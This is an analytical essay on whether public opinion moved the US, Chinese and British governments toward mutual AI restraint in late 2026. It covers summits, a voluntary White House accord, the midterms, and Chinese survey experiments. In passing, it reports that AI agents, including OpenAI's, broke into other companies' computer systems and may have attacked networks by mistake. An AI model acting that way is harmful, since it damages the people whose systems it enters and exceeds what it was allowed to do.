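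Researchers could have tested China's role by dividing the panel at random into three groups. One would answer a question about slowing AI that didn't mention China, another would first read that China would carry on, and the third would read that China would slow down too and that inspectors could check. Each person would get the same version every time. If Republicans turned against a slowdown only in the version where China carried on, Trump's argument about the race would have persuaded them without ending their support for a joint limit. If they turned against it in all three versions, they would more probably have been following Trump himself, since a verified joint slowdown addresses much of his argument about China.

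Repeated interviews might make people pay more attention to AI. A fresh sample in October, answering the same questions for the first time, would show whether this had distorted the results. The August interview is harder to get, because Amodei published his essay without warning and only researchers who were already following a panel on AI could have done one.

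## Whether governments changed course under public pressure in late 2026

Americans kept worrying about AI after Trump refused to slow it down, but a government can ignore public worry for years. Mutual restraint depends on whether leaders expect ignoring it to hurt them politically. Between late September and early December 2026, the Trump administration agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents, published a safety accord with six AI companies, and said that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Republicans also lost both houses of Congress.

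Pressure from voters could explain this, but so could trade diplomacy, company lobbying and alarm at AI systems that had broken into other people's computers. Those could influence a government even if the public weren't worried.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with Xi's.

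Late on the 25th, the White House nevertheless announced a US–China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Four days later Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", which involve evaluators from outside the companies and independent board-level oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).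 It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

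On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reported that the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

| Date | Step | Whose AI it would limit | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
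| 25 September | Dialogue and incident channel | Nobody's | Both governments had confirmed it |
| 29 September | White House accord | American companies' | Voluntary |
| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | Unclear | Trump said the leaders had not defined them |
| 19 November | Humans in military decisions | Both countries' armed forces | Neither side had explained how it would work |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | American companies' | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

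### The only joint limit

The military understanding is the only one of these steps that is clearly mutual restraint, since it would limit how both countries use AI. A channel for discussing incidents imposes no limits, and the accord applies only to American companies.

Bessent described the scope of the agreement between Trump and Xi in three different ways. In the interview reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would break the first version of the rule but satisfy the last.

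China's account was less specific. Its foreign ministry said Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The evidence for the September channel is stronger, because ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council. The Chinese text says "AI", however, although the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence".

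Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. With no inspectors or even an agreed text, voters would be unlikely to find out if a leader broke the promise, so audience costs would do little to make him keep it.

The AI measures that did have legal force had other purposes. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order for federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official usage. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. That limits AI development in China but not in the United States.

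### Why the two countries set up an incident channel

The timing is consistent with public pressure having played a part. ABC News reported that public concern about catastrophic AI risk had been growing before the leaders met. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit and focused on creating the channel. Those meetings came about a week after Amodei's essay and Trump's reply.

But the timing is also consistent with governments reacting to the incidents themselves, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. Both governments would then benefit from a quick way to say "this was an accident", whatever their citizens thought.

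The content of the agreement also fits this explanation better. Most Americans told pollsters in September that companies should slow down or stop, and a channel would not require them to do either. It makes more sense as a response to AI systems that attack networks by mistake than as a concession to people who want slower AI. Public pressure might still have made officials more eager to announce something.

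AI companies had also asked for something similar. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share security concerns. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council. Bessent was probably working on the channel before OpenAI published its statement, so he is unlikely to have got the idea from the statement, though companies may have suggested it privately.

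Xi's wishes and the trade talks could also explain the AI channel. Xi had called for shared rules on AI governance at a conference in Shanghai in July, before the September quarrel. The channel was also one item in a large package. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also opposed tolls on international waterways and a nuclear-armed Iran. The White House also announced lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Governments preparing for a summit look for points of agreement, and the channel was an easy one because it limits neither side.

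CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who has studied what dovish leaders must concede to win approval for arms treaties, told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition. She thought this made it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

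### An accord five weeks before an election

The White House accord is the step that voters most likely caused. Earlier in September, Trump had called concerns about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong president. By the end of the month, he was praising a document that called for outside evaluators. The election was five weeks away, and Republican candidates such as Mike Rogers had already broken with him over a slowdown.

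Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". But companies also need their customers' confidence, so these remarks are only weak evidence of concern about voters. Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could police itself. He did not mention public worry, but this proves little either way, since leaders often prefer not to be seen following polls.

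Safety failures are a strong rival explanation here too, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to them. But the *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings probably came too late to matter, since it appeared on 29 September, the day the companies signed.

Company influence is easier to see in the accord's terms, which Basu sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord adopted Amodei's idea of outside evaluators but not his proposal to limit the speed of progress, although most Americans wanted a slower pace.

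Voters may therefore have influenced the White House's decision to act, while the companies influenced what it did. Knopf found a similar pattern with protest and nuclear arms control. A page of voluntary promises would have been one of the easiest ways for a president to reassure voters before an election without upsetting the industry.

The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. Until it did, anyone checking the companies' work would depend on the companies' cooperation. The federal centre for AI safety might have provided a more independent check, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said in November that the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

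Even a binding version would have been a domestic rule. The people who most clearly wanted mutual restraint were organising separately. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI. The newsletter came out on 13 October, so the campaign was probably too new to have influenced either September agreement.

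### Whether AI decided votes in the midterms

Democrats won both houses by wide margins in the midterms. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), called AI a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. These are all domestic issues, and a candidate could promise to act on all of them without having a view on a deal with China.

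In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer concluded that AI mostly did not decide how people voted, though it found exceptions in some local races and ballot measures. This fits the earlier survey in which only 6% of registered voters named AI among their top two issues. People may find it easier to vote on AI locally, where a council can refuse a particular data centre.

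The Democrats won by such wide margins that a small national effect from AI is hard to detect. If AI moved one voter in a hundred towards them, it might have changed the result in a few very close seats, but they would have won anyway.

Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. This could mean that voters rewarded candidates who favoured safety, but a group's record also depends on which candidates it chose. If Democrats win 70% of contested races for reasons unrelated to AI, a group that backs eight Democrats and two Republicans should expect about 6.2 wins, while one that backs three Democrats and seven Republicans should expect about 4.2. The first group would look more successful even if neither changed any votes. A fair test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without a group's support.

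Politicians may not wait for that comparison, because their beliefs about the industry's spending can constrain them even if those beliefs are wrong. A member of Congress who feared that the industry would spend heavily against her has just watched it spend badly, and she may now feel freer to support regulation. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

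A month before the midterm elections, Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, described AI industry leaders as bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

An election can change AI policy even if few people vote on AI. Voters angry about prices might elect a Democratic majority that then regulates AI companies. That would be a kind of democratic control, but it would give a president little reason to think his position on AI had lost him votes. It would also do more for domestic rules than for mutual restraint with China, because Congress can pass laws but can't negotiate with Beijing.

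### Trump's position after the defeat

If the midterms had persuaded Trump that voters would punish his party over AI, he should have sounded more cautious afterwards. On 19 November, sixteen days after the vote, he told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. That was milder than calling the concerns a hoax, but in the same speech he said that the United States opposed attempts to control or stifle AI and would not allow them.

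Reports of Trump's APEC speech differ on what kind of AI regulation he opposed. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, reported that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The difference matters because someone who objects only to globalist rules could still accept a bargain between two governments or a strict American law, while opposition to all robust regulation rules out nearly everything the public had asked for.

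The understanding on military AI matches American opinion, since 74% of respondents in the earlier University of Maryland survey supported a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. But Bessent presented it as a major achievement of Trump's trip and said it had nothing to do with competition. He said American laboratories still had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Voters who feared losing to China could accept the deal as easily as voters who feared AI, and a hawkish president ran little risk of looking weak by making it.

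Xi's requests and trade explain Trump's agreement more simply than public pressure does. Xi used the phrase about keeping AI under human control in September, and he repeated the idea in Shenzhen. By agreeing with him in general terms, Trump could please his host without giving up much.

Neither leader had much reason to argue over what "minimum" meant, because each wanted something else from the other. Trump asked China to buy more from American farmers. China wanted the United States to stop adding export controls, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thought China's best hope was to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump. The two were expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

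One analyst, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, connected the summit to the election. He told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that a deal on agricultural trade could help Trump politically after his party's losses, particularly in farming states. Chen said farm trade was easier to advance than contentious subjects such as AI. So he thought Trump might want to please farm voters, who wanted exports.

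Rough numbers can help to keep these clues in proportion. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that fear of voters was or was not shaping Trump's AI policy. Each new event should change the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if he feared voters ÷ chance of the event if he did not)

This estimate assumes the accord had a 60% chance of happening if he feared voters and a 40% chance if he did not. That raises the odds that he feared them from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. It also assumes that a speech against regulation so soon after a heavy defeat had a 30% chance if he feared voters over AI and a 70% chance if he did not. That lowers the odds to about 0.64, a probability of 39%.

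These percentages are guesses, and there is a good argument for changing the second pair. Trump could not run for president again, and the next congressional elections were two years away, so he may have feared voters in September but stopped worrying about them in November. If so, the speech is weak evidence, and the estimate should stay nearer 60%. Either way, the evidence is too ambiguous for much confidence.

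### Deadlines before a new Congress

The deadlines of 3 December are harder to explain as an effort to win votes, because the election was over, but they are consistent with pressure from the incoming Congress. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, just before Democrats were due to take control. An executive facing a hostile hearing in February would rather describe an audit already under way than a promise from September.

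On this explanation, voters influenced the deadlines indirectly, by changing who could issue subpoenas. But no one would take a voluntary accord seriously for long without dates, and the task force might have set them in December even under a Republican Congress. The companies also had their own reasons to want better controls after a series of embarrassing break-ins. Seeing whether the White House still insists on the deadlines if Congress turns its attention elsewhere would help show how much congressional pressure mattered.

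The auditors might eventually help with mutual restraint, since a treaty on AI development would need people who know how to inspect a laboratory. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust auditors whom American companies had chosen and paid, and the accord places no requirements on Chinese companies.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than Trump in calling for restraint. On 30 November he urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be close to a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact in 2027 as president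 of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

In early December the compact was a British proposal, and less than two weeks earlier Trump had said he would oppose globalist regulation. Disclosure and independent checks would make AI development easier to monitor without necessarily slowing it. The compact could become mutual restraint if the United States and China both joined and accepted real limits on what their laboratories may do.

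Public pressure may have had little to do with Britain's position on AI regulation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. If public anger had been driving him, the bill should have appealed to him more, since domestic rules are easier to deliver than international ones.

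Burnham had other reasons to begin abroad. The G20 presidency gives Britain an unusual chance to lead, and most of the leading AI models come from American and Chinese companies, so a British law alone would not address much of the danger. Britain may also give up less through restraint, because it has less of a lead to lose. His stated warning was about the technology itself, and he may simply have believed it.

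Public opinion may still have influenced Burnham. British members of Parliament have responded to it in survey experiments, and a prime minister may expect voters to reward him for acting early on a danger they will care about later. Private polling or cabinet papers could show whether Burnham expected this. The public will probably have more influence if implementing the compact ever requires a British law, because members of Parliament would then have to vote on it and defend their votes at the next election.

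## Whether public pressure can work on the Chinese side

Mutual restraint requires both the American and Chinese governments to take part, but American voters can put pressure only on their own. China's leaders might accept a limit because of pressure from the Chinese public, pressure from other powerful people in the Communist Party, or their own view of the danger.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

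In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home whose approval a deal needs. Putnam called the range of deals that a side could get approved at home its win-set. The two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed in principle to cap the computing power they use to train AI, but are arguing over how high China's cap should be as a share of America's. Suppose also that Beijing will accept nothing below 70%, and that the highest share Congress would approve depends on how strongly American voters want a limit.

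| American public pressure for a limit | Most that Congress would approve | Possible deals | Deal if they meet in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | None | None |
| Moderate | 75% | 70% to 75% | 72.5% |
| Strong | 90% | 70% to 90% | 80% |

Moderate public pressure makes a deal possible. Strong pressure makes one easier to reach, but it also weakens the American negotiator. She can truthfully say under moderate pressure that Congress would reject anything above 75%, but if the pressure is strong, Beijing knows that Congress would approve 90% and can hold out for more. Americans who fear AI more than they fear China should probably accept the weaker bargaining position to make a deal easier to reach.

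The size of each range also depends on what happens without a deal. If Congress had already slowed American companies, China would lose less by refusing to sign, and Beijing might raise its minimum from 70% to 95%. The two ranges would then not overlap, even with strong American pressure. This assumes Chinese officials mainly worry about falling behind. If they worry more about accidents, an American slowdown might convince them that the offer was sincere and make them more flexible.

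Putnam also noticed that a government with few domestic constraints can be at a disadvantage, because nobody believes it when it says pressure at home means it cannot compromise. Beijing therefore has a reason to exaggerate the domestic pressure it faces. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often tells other governments that popular nationalism limits its room to compromise, although the party has extensive means of controlling public opinion.

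### Who could punish a Chinese leader

Fearon expected audience costs to favour democracies, where voters can remove a leader who breaks his word. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that this underestimates how far autocrats answer to people at home. In many autocracies, senior officials or officers can remove the leader. For their disapproval to make his threats or promises believable abroad, three things have to be true:

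- These people are able and willing to act together against him.
- They think badly of backing down.
- Foreign governments can see that he might lose power.

Weeks found that most kinds of autocracy were as successful as democracies at showing resolve in military disputes. Personalist regimes were an exception, because the leader can stop the elite from organising against him.

China's place in this scheme has become harder to judge. A collective party leadership might meet Weeks's conditions fairly well, but China abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and Xi Jinping has purged many senior officials and officers. If nobody near him can organise against him, he can sign an AI agreement without much bargaining at home, but he can also break it without much risk, so Washington would have less reason to believe his promise. Outsiders can't easily tell how secure he is, which is itself a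 problem under Weeks's third condition.

Ordinary Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, but they can protest. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argued that anti-foreign demonstrations are a signal to other governments because they are risky to allow and politically damaging to suppress. A government that allows protests over a disputed island makes it more dangerous for itself to give the island up. In *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (Kelley, 2019), Weiss described China's leaders as extremely afraid of criticism that could grow into a movement against the party.

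Public pressure on Beijing has mostly concerned territory and national pride. A Chinese movement for slower AI would need organisers, and the Communist Party is wary of independent organisers. If the public did constrain Beijing over AI, it might well be by opposing concessions to the United States.

### Tough talk and reasons for restraint

Surveys suggest that such objections are possible. Weiss drew on five surveys conducted between 1998 and 2016 and found that most respondents wanted China to rely more on its military and supported sending troops to reclaim disputed islands. Younger people, internet users and elites were more hawkish than other respondents. But she told Kelley that support for sending troops would fall by 20 percent if the question made clear that a fight would follow.

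In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested what Chinese leaders could say to manage such opinions. They ran two survey experiments in China, one about a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded people of selected recent events. Participants then judged how well their government was handling its territorial and maritime disputes.

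People in China disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, much as Americans did in Tomz's experiments. They approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, or when it stressed past injustices by foreign powers. A Chinese leader could use the same methods to build public support for an AI limit, by denouncing American bullying while signing the agreement and presenting it as a pause that would help China later.

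*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) looked more directly at concessions. In a 2015 experiment, Chinese participants read about a conflict between China and Japan in which China's leader backed down. The experiment compared approval of a plain concession with approval when the leader handled or explained it in one of five ways.

| What the leader did | Approval compared with a plain concession | Possible parallel for an AI limit |
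|---|---|---|
| Promised economic sanctions instead of force | Higher | Sign, but retaliate against American chip controls |
| Invoked China's "peaceful identity" | Higher | Present China as the responsible AI power |
| Cited the costs of conflict to development | Higher | Warn that an AI disaster would hurt growth |
| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher | Sign at the UN or the G20 |
| Gave way to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks | Sign under open American pressure |

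The parallels are only suggestive. An argument about development could work against an AI limit, because many Chinese people expect AI to make the country richer. Export controls on chips are also a much milder form of pressure than a military threat. Still, Quek and Johnston concluded that American attempts to force China to back down could make it harder for Chinese leaders to do so, if public opinion constrains them at all. An American president who boasted of forcing Beijing to accept a limit might please hawks at home but make the deal harder for Xi to defend.

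The Chinese public may also accept a concession more readily if China gets something in return. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports that a plurality of the Chinese public supported negotiating over hypothetical proposals in which China would back down on claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. If people will consider such a trade over territory, they might accept a ceiling on AI in return for, say, looser American export controls.

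Breaking an agreement could also lose the government public support. In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that people strongly disapproved when their government failed to follow through on threats or commitments, because they worried about China's international reputation. But if Beijing secretly broke an AI limit, state media would be unlikely to report it.

It is less clear whether any of this changes what Beijing does. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that over three decades China has tended to back down when it risked a major conflict, amid heavy rhetoric. This suggests that hawkish opinion has not stopped its leaders from retreating when they badly wanted to. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese nationalism, argues that citizens weigh up a conflict for themselves rather than simply following the state,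 and that falling support for hawkish policies can give leaders a reason to back down.

Foreign governments take Chinese public anger seriously, but they don't always respond as Beijing would like. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, concludes that a wave of online nationalism in 2012 helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports that displays of Chinese public anger in a hypothetical crisis made experts in the region think force was more likely, but generally moved them toward policies that went against Beijing's interests. If Chinese officials used public anger to resist an AI agreement, Americans might likewise become keener to race.

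### What Chinese respondents say about AI

Worry about AI seems much less common in China than in the United States. An Edelman survey reported in Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) found that 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States.

People who like a technology may still want rules for it. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two leading universities. Although 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Only 17% were worried that it could eventually threaten the human race.

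The students were less keen on a pause, with 43% opposing and 35% favouring a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. But 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. Evidently, many thought cooperation was necessary but did not want a pause.

The students answered more than two years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, and their views may have changed since. They are also far better educated than most Chinese people. Their opinions matter partly because some of them will probably run ministries or AI laboratories.

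*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a broader and more recent comparison, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal aimed either to strengthen safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The survey varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

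| Change in the proposal | Effect on the chance of being chosen, China | Effect, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +1.3 points | +16.8 points |
| Technology firms instead of government | −10.5 points | −2.8 points |
| International instead of national rules | −4.0 points | +0.4 points |

Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. People in most of the other countries favoured international rules. The researchers compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. Citizens of the two leading AI powers may see more to lose from rules that other countries help to write.

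The Chinese preference for national rules was fairly weak, though. Adding up the study's estimates gives the chance that people would choose a safety proposal made by governments and applied internationally, over an average alternative:

China: 56.6 + 1.3 − 4.0 = 53.9%

United States: 42.8 + 16.8 + 0.4 = 60.0%

The first number in each line is the chance for a national, government-made proposal to promote innovation, so the international safety proposal has a better than even chance in both countries. In Putnam's terms, the ranges of agreements the two publics would accept seem to overlap. Chinese respondents cared much more about having the government in charge than about keeping the rules national, and an agreement between states would satisfy them on government control.

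But "international" in this study meant rules agreed by many countries, and the definition included nothing about China having to let in inspectors or give up a chance of overtaking the United States. On military AI, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, yet the only joint limit the two governments had announced by December 2026 was about military decisions.

More worry in China would not necessarily produce more support for restraint either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement. People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of military AI, contrary to what the researchers expected. With other attitudes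 held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, compared with 0.45 points for each extra point of perceived benefit.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see AI as dangerous, expect other countries to build military versions, and conclude that their own country needs them too. Gallup's American respondents seemed to reason this way about autonomous weapons. People who call AI risky may instead simply think it is powerful, for good and ill. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't separate these explanations. Its figures also combine all nine countries, although the link between perceived risk and support was fairly consistent among them.

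Support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan than elsewhere, but the system that kills without human involvement was the least popular of the six uses in every country. When Chinese and American leaders agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, they were restricting the use that both publics liked least.

### How far to trust the answers

Chinese surveys are harder to interpret than American ones, partly because of who answers them. Online panels recruit people who use the internet and are willing to fill in questionnaires. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 46% of the Chinese sample had a high level of education and 15% a low one. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, but this cannot correct for differences between people who join panels and otherwise similar people who don't. Weiss found that Chinese internet users were more hawkish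 than the wider public, so online surveys might underestimate support for a deal with the United States.

Careless answers are a problem in both countries. In the same study, 31% of Chinese respondents and 44% of Americans failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions. The main results changed little when the researchers left these people out.

Self-censorship is harder to correct for. The students gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. Corvino and Li point out that support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States both matched government policy. If a fifth of the 61% who thought cooperation necessary were only repeating the official line, the real figure would be about 49%. However, the students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as their greatest concern about AI, which a cautious person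 would be unlikely to do to please the authorities.

Even an honest answer can depend on what the state has allowed people to hear. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law and then gave them a chance to send the government feedback. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42%, which implies that about 11% of the comparison group were willing to criticise it. Videos criticising the law raised critical feedback by 6.6 points.

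People could therefore be persuaded either way, but the Chinese government controls which videos circulate far more than an American president does. If Beijing wanted an AI agreement, it could probably build support by promoting arguments for one and suppressing arguments against it. It could also turn people against an agreement by presenting it as an American plot to hold China back. A survey taken before such a campaign would not reliably predict opinion after it.

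### Limits without public demand

The Chinese government can agree to a limit that its public has not asked for. Soviet leaders signed SALT I in 1972 without having to win an election, and Xi called for humans to keep control of AI at the 2026 summits although few Chinese people seem to have been demanding it. The ruling party has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls, because its rule depends on control. The experiments suggest that Chinese leaders could defend an agreement at home, particularly if they did not appear to be giving in to American threats.

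The same freedom makes a Chinese promise less reassuring, because Xi might have little to fear at home if he broke it. The United States would have to rely on inspections and on China's interest in keeping the agreement. Beijing would also probably accept only limits that suit it, such as vague principles or a ceiling that binds American companies first.

Opponents of restraint draw the harsher conclusion that public pressure restrains only democracies. They argue that American voters could force their companies to slow down while Chinese laboratories, backed by a more enthusiastic public, carried on. The evidence on Chinese opinion gives this argument some support, since nothing in it suggests that Chinese citizens would force their government to match an American slowdown.

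But the argument applies to rules that America adopts alone. It is much weaker against a limit that binds the United States only while China complies, because Beijing would gain nothing from American pressure for such a limit without complying itself. By late 2026, public pressure had not forced even unilateral restraint on American companies.

American voters can still influence Beijing indirectly, through what their government offers. If Democrats and Republicans both feared voters enough to support a joint limit, Chinese officials would have more reason to expect the offer to outlast the next election. Congress could keep its bargaining position by passing a limit that took effect only once inspectors had confirmed that China accepted the same one. But American companies could keep building more dangerous systems while negotiations lasted.
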